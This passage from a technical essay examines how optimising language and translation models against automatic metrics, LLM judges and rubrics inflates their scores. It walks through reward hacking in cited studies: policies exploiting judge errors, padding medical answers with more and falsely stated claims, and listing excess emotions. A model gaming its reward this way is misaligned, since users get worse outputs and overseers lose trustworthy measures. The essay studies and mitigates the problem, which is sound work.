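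About a third of the texts therefore account for the disagreement between the averages. Interference can't explain all of these cases, since COMET and chrF also disagreed on some texts in the control comparison. The high proportion of disagreements that now favoured COMET is stronger evidence of distortion.

### Filtering the training data

Pombal and colleagues also tested the indirect kind of interference. They trained a small model, Gemma-2B, on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. One version used a random sample. The other three used the examples that scored highest on COMETKiwi, xCOMET (a newer relative of COMET) and MetricX respectively, with each metric scoring translations without a reference translation. The three filtered sets had almost no examples in common.

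| Training examples | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | COMETKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24.36 | 21.70 | 76.78 | 59.71 | 67.79 | 70.19 | 3.78 |
| Chosen by COMETKiwi | 26.57 | 26.16 | 79.28 | 62.73 | 72.99 | 74.35 | 2.86 |
| Chosen by xCOMET | 26.13 | 24.16 | 77.51 | 59.05 | 68.54 | 75.27 | 2.97 |
| Chosen by MetricX | 24.04 | 23.07 | 78.74 | 61.87 | 72.08 | 74.85 | 2.66 |

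Every score improved over random selection except BLEURT after filtering by xCOMET, and chrF after filtering by MetricX. Lexical and neural metrics make different kinds of mistakes, so their agreement is good evidence that filtering improved the translations.

It's much harder to say which filter was best, because each of the three trained metrics gave the highest score to the model trained on the data that metric had selected. Both lexical metrics gave the highest score to the model trained on COMETKiwi's selection, which is some reason to choose COMETKiwi, but lexical metrics are crude measures.

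Filtering probably did less damage because it used the metric only to select existing translations, not to score the model's own outputs. The model then learned general patterns from the selected translations. Using the metric as a reward is also indirect interference, but the metric then scores the model's outputs repeatedly, and training adjusts the model towards whatever scores well. So the contrast between filtering and MBR doesn't show that indirect interference is always milder.

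### Why a second metric can be wrong in the same way

A common precaution is to optimise one metric and report another. This works only if the two don't share errors. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a reward-model ensemble, that quality has a variance of 1, while the shared error and each metric's private error have variances of 0.5. If selection by metric A raises A by 2 points, quality accounts for 1 point of the gain on average, and the shared error and A's private error account for 0.5 each. Metric B then rises by 1.5 points on average, which is closer to the true improvement than A's 2 points but still 50% too high.

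A metric with a fully independent error would rise by 1 on average, which equals the real gain. It could be very noisy on single texts and still measure that gain accurately over a large test set.

Neural translation metrics are unlikely to be independent in this sense, since their developers train them on similar human ratings with similar architectures. Pombal and colleagues found that using BLEURT for MBR distorted COMET scores relative to chrF in much the same way as using COMET itself, though less strongly. They also report a correlation of 0.75 between COMET and BLEURT on individual texts, but this is weaker evidence because two good metrics should correlate simply by both tracking quality. The relevant correlation is between their errors, and measuring it requires human ratings.

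### What human raters thought of MBR translations

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, collected human ratings of translations chosen with many different metrics. They sampled 128 translations of each text from Gemini 1.0 Pro, then selected one using minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding for metrics that need a reference, or by taking the highest-scoring sample for those that don't. For each of six language pairs, raters marked every error in the translations of 400 source segments, using professional-style error annotation. Each translation received a score from 0 to 25, where 0 is best, and the same rater scored all the translations of a given segment.

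Choosing translations by a single metric generally didn't improve on greedy decoding, and in several cases it was significantly worse, including MBR with MetricX from Chinese to English. Many of the same translations had scored clearly better on other neural metrics. Averaged over all 14 language pairs, MBR with MetricX raised scores on one version of xCOMET from 82.3 to 85.5 and on one version of COMETKiwi from 76.8 to 79.0. But COMET fell from 85.2 to 84.9, BLEURT from 77.3 to 76.6 and chrF from 57.2 to 50.3, so whether a second metric would have revealed the problem depended on which one the team chose.

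The table gives human error scores for Chinese-to-English translation by type of text. The ensemble, which combines several metrics, is one of the repairs discussed below.

| Type of text | Greedy | MBR with MetricX | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 3.56 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| User reviews | 2.28 | 2.93 | 2.06 |
| Manuals | 1.70 | 2.60 | 1.58 |

For user reviews, MBR with MetricX cut the fluency part of the error score from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the accuracy part from 1.23 to 2.36. The text became smoother but less accurate, which makes it worse for a reader who can't check the Chinese.

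In one example from Kovacs and colleagues, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller replies that it hasn't yet but can go out in the afternoon. MBR with MetricX or xCOMET chose a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. One reason they suggest for such errors is that MBR with MetricX compares a candidate only with the other samples, not with the source, so it can choose a fluent invention that appears in many samples.

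Earlier studies found that people preferred MBR translations to greedy ones. Kovacs and colleagues think MBR's gains used to come mainly from fluency and style, which recent language models already handle well without it. With little fluency left to gain, the loss of accuracy matters more. This is plausible, but they tested only one translation model, and only one rater scored each translation.

### A weaker translator and six metrics

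A later experiment with a much weaker model fits that explanation. *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) used M2M100, a translation model with 418 million parameters, to translate from English to German, with 256 candidates per text and six metrics. When COMET was the utility metric, COMET scores rose by 8.0 points over a baseline without MBR, COMETKiwi by 4.9 and BLEURT by 3.3, while BLEU fell by only 0.5. Much of the improvement is probably real, since a weak model's samples vary widely in quality and selecting with even a flawed metric can avoid the worst of them.

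Soetedjo and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that MBR overfits to every utility metric. Each metric reached its highest score when it was used for selection, but the regressional effect predicts this even when the text is improving. With chrF as the utility metric and 256 pseudo-references, all six metrics went up. The study also had no human ratings to settle the cases where the metrics disagreed.

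A sentence about a committee that postpones a meeting illustrates the harmful kind of selection. The reference and the baseline both use the normal German verb, "verschieben". MBR decoding with chrF chose a translation with "postponieren", which looks like an English word with a German ending. ChrF rose from 52.8 to 54.2, while COMET fell by a point.

Soetedjo and colleagues warn that larger pools give MBR more chances to exploit the metric, but their experiment doesn't test this. They always used 256 candidates and varied only the number of pseudo-references. Going from 4 to 256 pseudo-references reduced the loss of BLEU under COMET from 1.3 points to 0.5. More pseudo-references make each candidate's average score steadier. Over-optimisation should get worse only with more candidates, which would strengthen the selection.

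The most extreme failures were reported earlier. In 2023, Yan and colleagues found that models optimised for BLEURT could produce absurd translations with high BLEURT scores (cited in Pombal et al.).

### Two years of rankings at WMT

A version of Tower-v2 entered in WMT 2024 used MBR decoding with COMET. According to Pombal and colleagues, automatic metrics ranked it first in all 11 language pairs, but human raters did not. For English to Chinese, Pombal and colleagues compared its lead over four systems that hadn't used COMET with GPT-4's lead over the same four. COMET exaggerated Tower's lead relative to the human scores, but not GPT-4's.

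The 2025 conference allows a more detailed comparison because the organisers published two rankings. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) used only automatic metrics in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*. For most languages they combined five scores, from xCOMET, MetricX, COMETKiwi and two language models prompted to grade translations. They warned that some teams had optimised their systems for these metrics, and that human evaluation would replace the ranking.

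A few months later, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reported human ratings of the leading systems in 16 language pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system, had come first by the metrics in all but one. The table shows how it did in the human evaluation for five of those pairs. The official ranks are ranges because some systems are statistically tied, and they count the human translation as an entrant.

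| From English to | Automatic rank | Human rank | Human score (out of 100) | Best machine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1 | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Russian | 1 | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Estonian | 1 | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| Japanese | 1 | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT shared the top rank in only two pairs, English to Italian and English to Korean. Its developers had trained it by GRPO with two rewards: a larger version of xCOMET and a grading prompt called GEMBA run on the language model DeepSeek V3. The automatic ranking included a smaller xCOMET and the same kind of grading prompt run on GPT-4.1 and Command A. The rewards and the ranking metrics were therefore closely related, though none were identical. The official findings describe this training as only a possible explanation for the discrepancy.

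That caution is justified because interference can't explain every result in the table. In Egyptian Arabic, human raters also gave scores below 4 out of 100 to Command R7B and Aya Expanse 8B, two general-purpose models that the organisers had added. Perhaps these systems wrote standard Arabic where the raters wanted Egyptian, and most of the metrics couldn't distinguish the two. For English to Maasai, the organisers ranked systems by chrF++, a lexical metric that was not among Shy-hunyuan-MT's reported rewards. Shy-hunyuan-MT still ranked first by chrF++ and sixth with human raters, though every system translated badly into Maasai.

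Training on metrics also clearly didn't ruin the system. It was the best-rated system in 10 language pairs among entries limited to open models of at most 20 billion parameters. In Russian it beat GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. The rewards probably helped make it a good small translator, and evaluation metrics related to those rewards then made it look like the best of any size.

The automatic ranking also has consequences that human evaluation doesn't correct. The organisers didn't have the resources to rate every system, so they used the metrics to choose which ones people would rate, usually 18 per language pair. A system with an inflated score can therefore displace a better one. For systems that aren't chosen, the automatic ranking remains the official result.

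### Long lists of emotion words

Interference also occurs outside translation. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to watch a short video and list the emotions of the person in it, with no restriction on the words it could use. The task's official metric compares the model's words with those of human annotators. It first groups synonyms using emotion wheels, diagrams that arrange emotion words by meaning, so "joyful" can match "happy". Lian and colleagues used this metric as the reward for GRPO and then reported it as the main result.

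The model began to write long lists of emotions. The metric disregards synonyms, so repeating an emotion in other words doesn't lower the score, and each new emotion word is another chance to match the annotators. A user would get a list of feelings with little indication of which ones the person being described showed.

Lian and colleagues then multiplied the reward by a penalty for lists longer than the annotators'. With k words from the model and n from the annotators, the three versions they tried are

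P₁ = 1/(k − n + 1), P₂ = n/k, P₃ = log n / log k

for k greater than n, and 1 otherwise. If the annotators gave two words and the model gives eight, the reward shrinks to 14%, 25% or 33% of its value. The paper describes P₃ as the mildest, which is true in this example. But if the annotators gave only one word, log n is 0 and P₃ removes the whole reward as soon as the model writes a second word.

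| Training | Score on the official metric |
|---|---|
| Same data without reinforcement learning | 62.84 |
| Metric as reward, no length penalty | 68.39 |
| Metric as reward with P₁ | 67.60 |
| Metric as reward with P₂ | 67.79 |
| Metric as reward with P₃ | 68.05 |

All three penalties stopped the overlong lists but slightly lowered the score. A team that chose its model by the official metric alone would have kept the version with the long lists, but the researchers also looked at the outputs.

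The penalised models still scored about five points higher than the model without reinforcement learning, so overlong lists can't explain most of the gain. The model also improved on four other emotion datasets, in one case from 78.80 to 93.75, while its scores on four sentiment datasets fell slightly. But these results also depend on metrics based on emotion wheels, and the study didn't ask people to compare the lists, so it is less certain how much better the shorter lists are.

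### Combining metrics

The fix with the strongest support from human ratings is to choose translations using several metrics at once. In the version that raters scored best, Kovacs and colleagues had each metric rank all 128 samples, then chose the sample with the best average rank. The metrics included MetricX, COMET, BLEURT and several lexical metrics. This version's translations were significantly better than greedy ones overall, and the best of any method tested in five of the six language pairs. The gains weren't uniform, as the higher error score for Chinese news in the earlier table shows.

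Combining metrics works to the extent that they have different flaws. In the example of the seller, MetricX and xCOMET gave the out-of-stock translation better scores than the greedy one, but COMET and COMETKiwi scored it worse, and the ensembles chose other translations. However, selecting translations with a dozen metrics makes all of them less reliable for evaluating the result, which leaves a team with few metrics to report.

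Combining metrics only at the evaluation stage is less convincing. WMT25's automatic ranking did this, and it failed for Egyptian Arabic. The grading prompt run on GPT-4.1 gave its five highest scores to the five machine systems that people rated highest. (One of the five was GPT-4.1 itself, so some favouritism is possible.) But three of the ensemble's five scores came from closely related trained metrics, which all put Shy-hunyuan-MT first or joint first. Averaging can't reveal that kind of overlap, and it carried their error into the final ranking, where none of the five systems people rated highest placed above eighth.

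Soetedjo and colleagues try to repair MBR by filtering its scores. They arrange the scores of all candidates against all pseudo-references in a matrix, rescale them, and use singular value decomposition to split the matrix into components. They keep only the strongest few components before choosing a winner. The method assumes that real agreement between translations forms a simple pattern, while the metric's quirks appear as noise. They report substantial gains across a range of metrics when the utility metric is neural, but less success when it is a surface metric.

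The decomposition should help against erratic scores but seems less suited to a steady bias. If COMET gives a fluent but wrong candidate a bonus against every pseudo-reference, that bonus raises a whole row of the matrix and looks just like agreement among the pseudo-references, so the decomposition would probably keep it.

### Correcting the inflated score

Pombal and colleagues correct the score rather than the translations. Their method, MINTADJUST, trains a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, on translations that no metric has influenced. The model learns to predict a text's COMET score from its scores on chrF, COMETKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX. It then predicts COMET scores for the translations that MBR selected. These predictions replace the inflated COMET scores and should be closer to what COMET would have been without interference.

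They tested the method on the 2024 Tower-v2 system and measured how well each metric reproduced the human comparisons. For each pair of systems, soft pairwise accuracy is

1 − |pʰ − pᵐ|

where pʰ is the p-value for the hypothesis that people prefer one system to the other, and pᵐ is the p-value for the same hypothesis about the metric. The result is an average over pairs. A metric gets full marks only if it is as confident as the human ratings justify.

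| Metric | All pairs that include Tower-v2 | Pairs with a strong rival |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| COMET, unadjusted | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

Over all pairs, the correction improved accuracy by a negligible 0.0001. Against the strong rivals (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), it improved accuracy by 0.0071. There are only 32 such comparisons over the 11 language pairs, so this gain equals about a quarter of one comparison.

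More surprisingly, unadjusted COMET did at least as well as the other single metrics, even though it had been used to choose Tower's translations. One likely reason is that most of the other systems were worse than Tower-v2, so a metric that overrated Tower still ranked the pair correctly. Every metric was much less accurate when the other system was strong, which is when an inflated score can change the result. ChrF did badly in both columns. It has little in common with COMET, but a metric also has to track quality to be a useful check.

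Other versions of MINTADJUST did better. Accuracy over all pairs rose to 0.8656 when the inputs were only reference-based metrics and the training translations came from all the other systems. This was the highest of 18 combinations that Pombal and colleagues compared on the same test data, so it needs confirmation on another year's systems. A simpler method, which averages rescaled scores text by text, also improved to 0.8457 with the same inputs, so much of the benefit may come from the choice of metrics.

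MINTADJUST's inputs are another weakness, because xCOMET and MetricX share some of COMET's errors and their scores rise along with COMET's. The method also requires an evaluator to know which metric influenced a system, but three of the WMT25 entries came with no information about how they worked.

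## Language models as both reward and judge

In the Egyptian Arabic ranking at WMT25, a prompted language model identified the best systems when the trained metrics failed to. This kind of LLM judge is a large language model that grades or compares texts by following written instructions. It can assess meaning, which word counts cannot, so it may detect a sentence broken by a stray full stop, a story that contradicts itself or two stories with the same plot. But training can exploit a judge's mistakes just as it exploits a formula's, and developers often use the same judge, or a closely related model, for both the reward and the benchmark.

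### How a judge grades a text

In pointwise grading, the judge's prompt contains the user's request, one answer and some instructions, and asks for a number. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a scale from 0 to 9. Because a language model assigns a probability to each possible number, they could use the expected score as the reward:

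s = Σ x × p(x)

where p(x) is the judge's probability for the score x. If a judge gives 6 a probability of 0.1, 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the reward is 7.2. The decimals separate answers that would otherwise all receive a 7.

In pairwise grading, the judge compares two answers and picks the better one. For GRPO, an answer's reward can then be the share of the other answers in its group that it beats. A group of eight needs 28 comparisons instead of eight gradings, and Liu and colleagues found that pairwise training took about six times as long. But the average reward in a group is always one half, so a policy can't push it towards the top of a scale. A trick that wins comparisons still raises an answer's reward until every answer in the group uses it.

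The judge doesn't have to be a better writer than the model it trains. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, had Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, pick the best of several stories it had written itself. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen stories to single attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of stories. For a choice between two stories, the expected gain in quality over a random pick is

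gain = E[|Δ| × (q − ½)]

where |Δ| is the difference in quality and q is the probability that the judge picks the better story. If the difference is always 0.2 and the judge is right 70% of the time, the gain is 0.04. It falls to zero if the stories become equally good or the judge can no longer tell them apart. If training moves the policy towards texts that the judge misreads, q can drop below one half, and the judge then makes the stories worse.

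A benchmark that uses the same judge would score those misreadings as improvements, which is metric interference with a language model as the metric. Pombal and colleagues used Prometheus 2, a language model trained to grade text, to select Chinese-to-English translations. The average Prometheus 2 rating rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78. As with translation metrics, a judge related to the first may share some of its errors.

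### Length-controlled win rates

On AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares a model's answers with a baseline's, a model could raise its win rate by writing more, because LLM judges tend to favour longer answers, as trained reward models do. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues introduced a correction, the length-controlled win rate, which comes from a logistic regression on the judge's verdicts:

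P(model's answer preferred) = σ(θ + φ × tanh(d/s) + ψ × γₓ)

Here σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model, d is the model's answer length minus the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and γₓ is the difficulty of request x. The regression estimates the model's general advantage (θ), the effect of length (φ), and how much the advantage depends on difficulty (ψ). Because the tanh function levels off, extra length has little further effect once an answer is already much longer than the baseline's. To get the length-controlled win rate, the benchmark removes the length term and averages the predicted probabilities over all requests.

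Suppose θ is 0, φ is 0.6, and difficulty is ignored. If an answer is longer than the baseline's by exactly s, the judge prefers it with probability 0.61. Without the length term, the probability is 0.5, so the whole advantage comes from length. Correcting for length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

The regression doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail, so it may lower a model's score too much when its longer answers are better. It also corrects only for length. If a model puts bullet points in every answer and the judge scores those answers higher for it, θ counts the effect as quality. Arena-Hard has a broader correction, called style control, that also accounts for headings, lists and bold type. A confident tone or flattery would still raise a model's score, because neither correction measures them.

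### Judges that favour their own students

A judge may also favour the habits of a particular language model. Many developers train a student model on answers written by a stronger model, then use that stronger model or a related one to evaluate the student. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this inflates the student's score in *Preference Leakage*.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and separate copies of two student models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, were trained on each set of answers. The students started from versions that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, because that training might already have included another model's answers. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the students against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

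Write W(i, j) for the win rate that judge j gives to the student trained on model i's answers, and W̄ᵢ for the average of W(i, i) and W(i, j). The preference leakage score for two models i and j is

PLS = ½ × [(W(i, i) − W̄ᵢ)/W̄ᵢ + (W(j, j) − W̄ⱼ)/W̄ⱼ]

The score is a relative difference, not a difference in percentage points. If two students win equally often on average, a score of 23.6% means that each student wins 61.8% of the time under its own judge and 38.2% under the other judge.

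The table shows how the score varied with the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data. All the students were Mistral 7B, and the comparison was between the GPT and Gemini sides.

| Relation of judge to data writer | Arena-Hard (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7 | 18.4 | 23.6 |
| Data writer trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 17.8 | 20.7 | 19.3 |
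| Data writer trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 18.3 | 26.3 | 22.3 |
| Same family, same series | 10.1 | 7.6 | 8.9 |
| Same family, different series | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

Putting an intermediate model between the judge and the student hardly weakened the effect. In the second and third rows, a Mistral model learned from the judge's answers and then wrote the data for a new student, which had never seen the judge's text. Using another model from the same family as the judge reduced the bias more. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, from the same series as the data writers, showed less than half the bias, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed very little. These older models may also be less consistent judges, which would lower the bias score for a different reason.

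Using the same model to train and judge the students didn't always produce the bias. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as the two judges, the leakage score was −0.1% for the Mistral students and 1.7% for the Qwen students. All the large scores came from pairs that included Gemini, so leakage may depend on how much the two judges' preferences differ. AlpacaEval 2.0's measures against length bias didn't prevent leakage.

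To find out what the judges were responding to, Li, Sun and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their characteristic style, formatting or wording while keeping the meaning. For GPT and Gemini, removing style, formatting and wording lowered the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, 9.8% and 11.2% respectively. For Llama and Gemini, removing style or formatting lowered it from 18.8% to about 14.5%, but removing wording had little effect. Any rewriting also makes the two students' answers more alike, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of the three features, but surface habits clearly account for part of the bias. Asking a judge whether it recognises a text is a poor test for leakage, because the judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, even though a small trained classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of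 the time.

The training method also made a large difference. When the large models chose between two existing answers for DPO instead of writing the answers, the score was 5.2%. This setup is closer to using a judge as a reward, but it doesn't establish that doing so is safe, because the judges made only one round of choices from a fixed set of answers.

The main experiment had no human ratings, so it shows how much the judges disagree but not which judge's verdicts are closer to a reader's.

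### From a rubric to a reward

A single grade leaves the judge to decide what quality means. A rubric instead lists separate criteria for a good answer, each with a weight, and the judge decides whether the answer meets each one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn these verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1:

R = [Σ₊ w × g + Σ₋ |w| × (1 − g)] / Σ |w|

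where w is a criterion's weight and g is 1 if the judge decides that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. The sum Σ₊ covers desirable properties. The sum Σ₋ covers undesirable ones, which have negative weights and earn credit when they are absent.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that in a weighted sum, easy criteria can outweigh a critical one. Suppose a user describes symptoms of a heart attack. The rubric gives 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, and 2 points each for clear language, helpful headings and a list of questions for the doctor. An answer that meets only the three easy criteria scores 6/11, or 0.55. One that only says to call an ambulance scores 5/11, or 0.45. If these are the only two answers in the group, GRPO will make the first one more likely, even though it is dangerous.

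Generic criteria cause a related problem. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) note that requirements such as "well-organized" recur across many prompts. A policy that opens every answer with a neat bulleted summary could satisfy that criterion on every prompt where it appears, whatever else the answer contains.

### Stray strings in short stories

Motwani and colleagues used rubrics to train Qwen3-4B to write short stories. Their baseline applied the same rubric throughout training and gave each story an absolute score. The judge appears to have been an unchanged copy of Qwen3-4B, as in their own method. The reward rose almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its starting version levelled off after a few hundred steps.

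Some of the resulting stories contained stray non-English strings. One begins with a character who has covered small-town oddities, but a jumble of symbols appears where the name of a newspaper should presumably be. A score for repeated n-grams, which was not part of the reward, rose from 11.51 to 13.58, but fell to 7.52 with the researchers' own method. The researchers don't report how often the stray strings appeared, but a judge that assesses meaning should have penalised them.

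The training method Rubric Curriculum RL compares stories in pairs on one criterion at a time. It starts with how well the story follows the prompt and adds a criterion every 100 steps, up to 13. The newest criterion receives half the weight and the earlier ones share the rest. The researchers chose this interval after training models on single criteria. Each model's score on its criterion kept improving, but the overall quality of its stories peaked at around step 100 and then declined.

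The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained model won against the starting model.

| Benchmark and judge | Fixed rubric (%) | Rubric Curriculum RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FictionBench, GPT-5.2 | 57.5 | 73.9 |
| Creative Writing V3, GPT-5.2 | 61.1 | 69.3 |
| Creative Writing V3, Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.7 | 59.2 |
| Creative Writing V3, DeepSeek V3.2 | 53.9 | 65.4 |
| Three human annotators | Not tested | 70.5 |

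None of these judges supplied the reward. The annotators had professional experience in creative writing, and each compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model had written which. They agreed moderately well (Fleiss' κ was 0.548). Their preference is good evidence that a 4-billion-parameter model can improve its stories by using its own judgement as the reward. They didn't read stories from the fixed-rubric model, so it's unclear whether readers would have found those better or worse than the starting model's.

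The automatic results are not fully independent of training. FictionBench used a different judge, GPT-5.2, but the judge's instructions mention originality, coherence, plot and following the prompt, all of which were also training criteria. Most of the gain on FictionBench came from comparing stories during training instead of grading them. Pairwise comparison with the full rubric from the start had a win rate of 69.6%, compared with 55.7% for the curriculum with absolute scores.

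### How much of the gain survives another judge

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical and scientific questions, with the cheap gpt-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, gpt-4o-mini and claude-sonnet-4-6, a stronger model from another company, both graded its answers to questions from separate benchmarks. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on similar questions with either a weak or a strong judge. They tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

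| Subject | Training judge | Independent test | Best test score | Test score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | gpt-4o-mini | claude-sonnet-4-6 | 31.2% | About 28% |
| Science | gpt-4o-mini | claude-sonnet-4-6 | 67.5% | About 46% |
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | HealthBench | 0.293 | Three-quarters of the gain left |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | HealthBench | 0.316 | 0.316 |

With the weak judge, the answers' scores on the independent test rose at first and then fell. In the first row, they peaked at around step 240, but gpt-4o-mini's own score for the same answers kept rising, reaching 72% by step 600. Yang and colleagues point out that a stronger judge that was merely harsher by a constant amount would not produce a falling curve, but they accept that its errors might change along with the policy. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward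 Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid that uncertainty by planting known biases in the judge, so they can see when a policy begins to exploit them.

Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step. All answers to the same prompt were still scored on the same criteria, so their rewards remained comparable. In science, dropping about half the criteria raised the average test score over the last 200 steps from 50.4% to 57.4%. The score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when all the criteria were kept. Motwani and colleagues also tried randomly omitting criteria from their fixed rubric. The win rate on FictionBench rose from 57.5% to 65.7%, but GPT-5.2's figure on Creative Writing V3 fell from 61.1% to 55.4%.

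A judge's accuracy before training poorly predicts its accuracy during training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted about 10% of all medical criteria, measured against a majority of three stronger models. Mahmoud and colleagues then looked only at the criteria that the judge had begun to accept since the previous checkpoint. All three stronger models rejected 39% of these early in training and 65% at the end. The judge typically erred by accepting an answer that met half of a two-part criterion, or one that mentioned the right topic without making the required claim. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share that all three rejected stayed between 15% and 21%.

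Liu and colleagues found a similar result with judges trained to imitate a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. On ordinary answers, the largest judge that scored without reasoning agreed closely with gpt-oss-120b (Krippendorff's α was 0.88). Yet every policy trained on such judges eventually got lower scores from gpt-oss-120b, while most reached the top score of 9 from their own judge. Larger judges only delayed the decline. Giving a judge rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b raised the agreement to 0.90 but didn't prevent the decline. Liu and colleagues also found that uninformative responses could get high scores from GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, with style control applied, so a high score from a different judge doesn't prove quality.

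An accurate judge can also reward worse answers if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to compare the medical model before and after training with the strong judge. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% without it. In ratings made without the rubric on a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the starting model on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness.

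This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to checking that claims were true or that something was absent. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should mention, but they can't list every way it might mislead. Under these rubrics, a policy can earn most of the reward by adding material, and the trained model's answers did become longer, with more claims and more false ones.

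No humans compared the two medical models, so the judges' verdict without a rubric could also be wrong. The three judges agreed with human graders about as well as human graders usually agree with one another, but only when deciding whether an answer met a given criterion. HealthBench can't confirm the verdict either, because about three-quarters of its rubric weight also goes to what an answer contains. The steady rise in HealthBench scores with the strong judge could therefore partly come from the same tendency to add material.

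## Checking success with evidence outside the training score

HealthBench played no part in training the medical models, but it and the training rubrics probably gave high scores to the same kind of answer. So keeping a measure out of the reward is not enough to make it a good check on the result.

### What makes an evaluator independent

An independent evaluator can still make mistakes, but it should make them for different reasons than the reward does. It should be trained on different data, because two parsers trained on the same treebank will probably misparse the same sentences. It should also respond to different features of the text, because a reward model and an LLM judge may both score long answers higher even if they share no training examples. Finally, the team must not have used the evaluator to choose checkpoints, settings or finished outputs.

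A strong correlation between two evaluators' scores, such as COMET's and BLEURT's, doesn't show that they share errors. Suppose quality has a variance of 1. Two evaluators' scores will correlate at 0.75 if each has an error variance of 1, half of it shared, but also if each has an error variance of 1/3, none of it shared. To tell these cases apart, a team can put all the scores and human ratings on one scale, subtract the ratings from each evaluator's scores, and check whether the remainders correlate. Each text should have several raters, because a single rater's mistake would appear in both remainders and make the evaluators look more alike than they are.

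An evaluator's score also has to change when a text contains the kinds of damage that training might cause. A simple test is to damage good texts, for example by replacing every "said" with a different verb. If the score hardly changes, as happened with SARI when Tanprasert and Kauchak inserted stray full stops, the evaluator can't detect that fault.

### Consulting the same evaluator repeatedly

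Suppose a team saves ten equally good checkpoints, and a second parser would accept 75% of each one's texts in the long run. With 400 texts per checkpoint, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 400), or 2.2 percentage points. The highest of ten independent results is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value. The winner will therefore look about 3.3 points better than it is. (If all the checkpoints answer the same prompts, some of their luck coincides and the bias is smaller.)

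A search that builds on earlier results can inflate a score much further. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on machine-learning competitions, describes how a contestant can climb a leaderboard without learning anything about the task. In a simple version, the test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the contestant submits 100 sets of random answers. The contestant reverses every set that scored below 50%, then answers each question by majority vote among the sets. The sets now beat chance by an average of about 1.3 points on these questions, and the vote combines those small advantages into a score of about 60%. The contestant would still score 50% on new questions.

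Ordinary reuse of a test set often does less damage. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for a benchmark that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, and by larger margins. If reuse had caused the fall, those margins should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

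This is less reassuring for a team that checks its text with a parser or an LLM judge. ImageNet's labels are mostly correct, so a model with high accuracy has at least classified those images well. A parser makes systematic errors, and choosing the checkpoint with the highest parser score favours text whose score is inflated by those errors. Testing on fresh prompts would remove the effect of luck in the ten-checkpoint example, but not the effect of these errors. The team therefore needs one evaluator for choosing checkpoints and another that it doesn't use until it has made every choice.

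### Reading the two curves

A team can plot the reward score and an independent score at each training checkpoint, using the same held-out prompts. The two scores usually have different units, so dividing each by its standard deviation across the starting model's texts makes them easier to compare.

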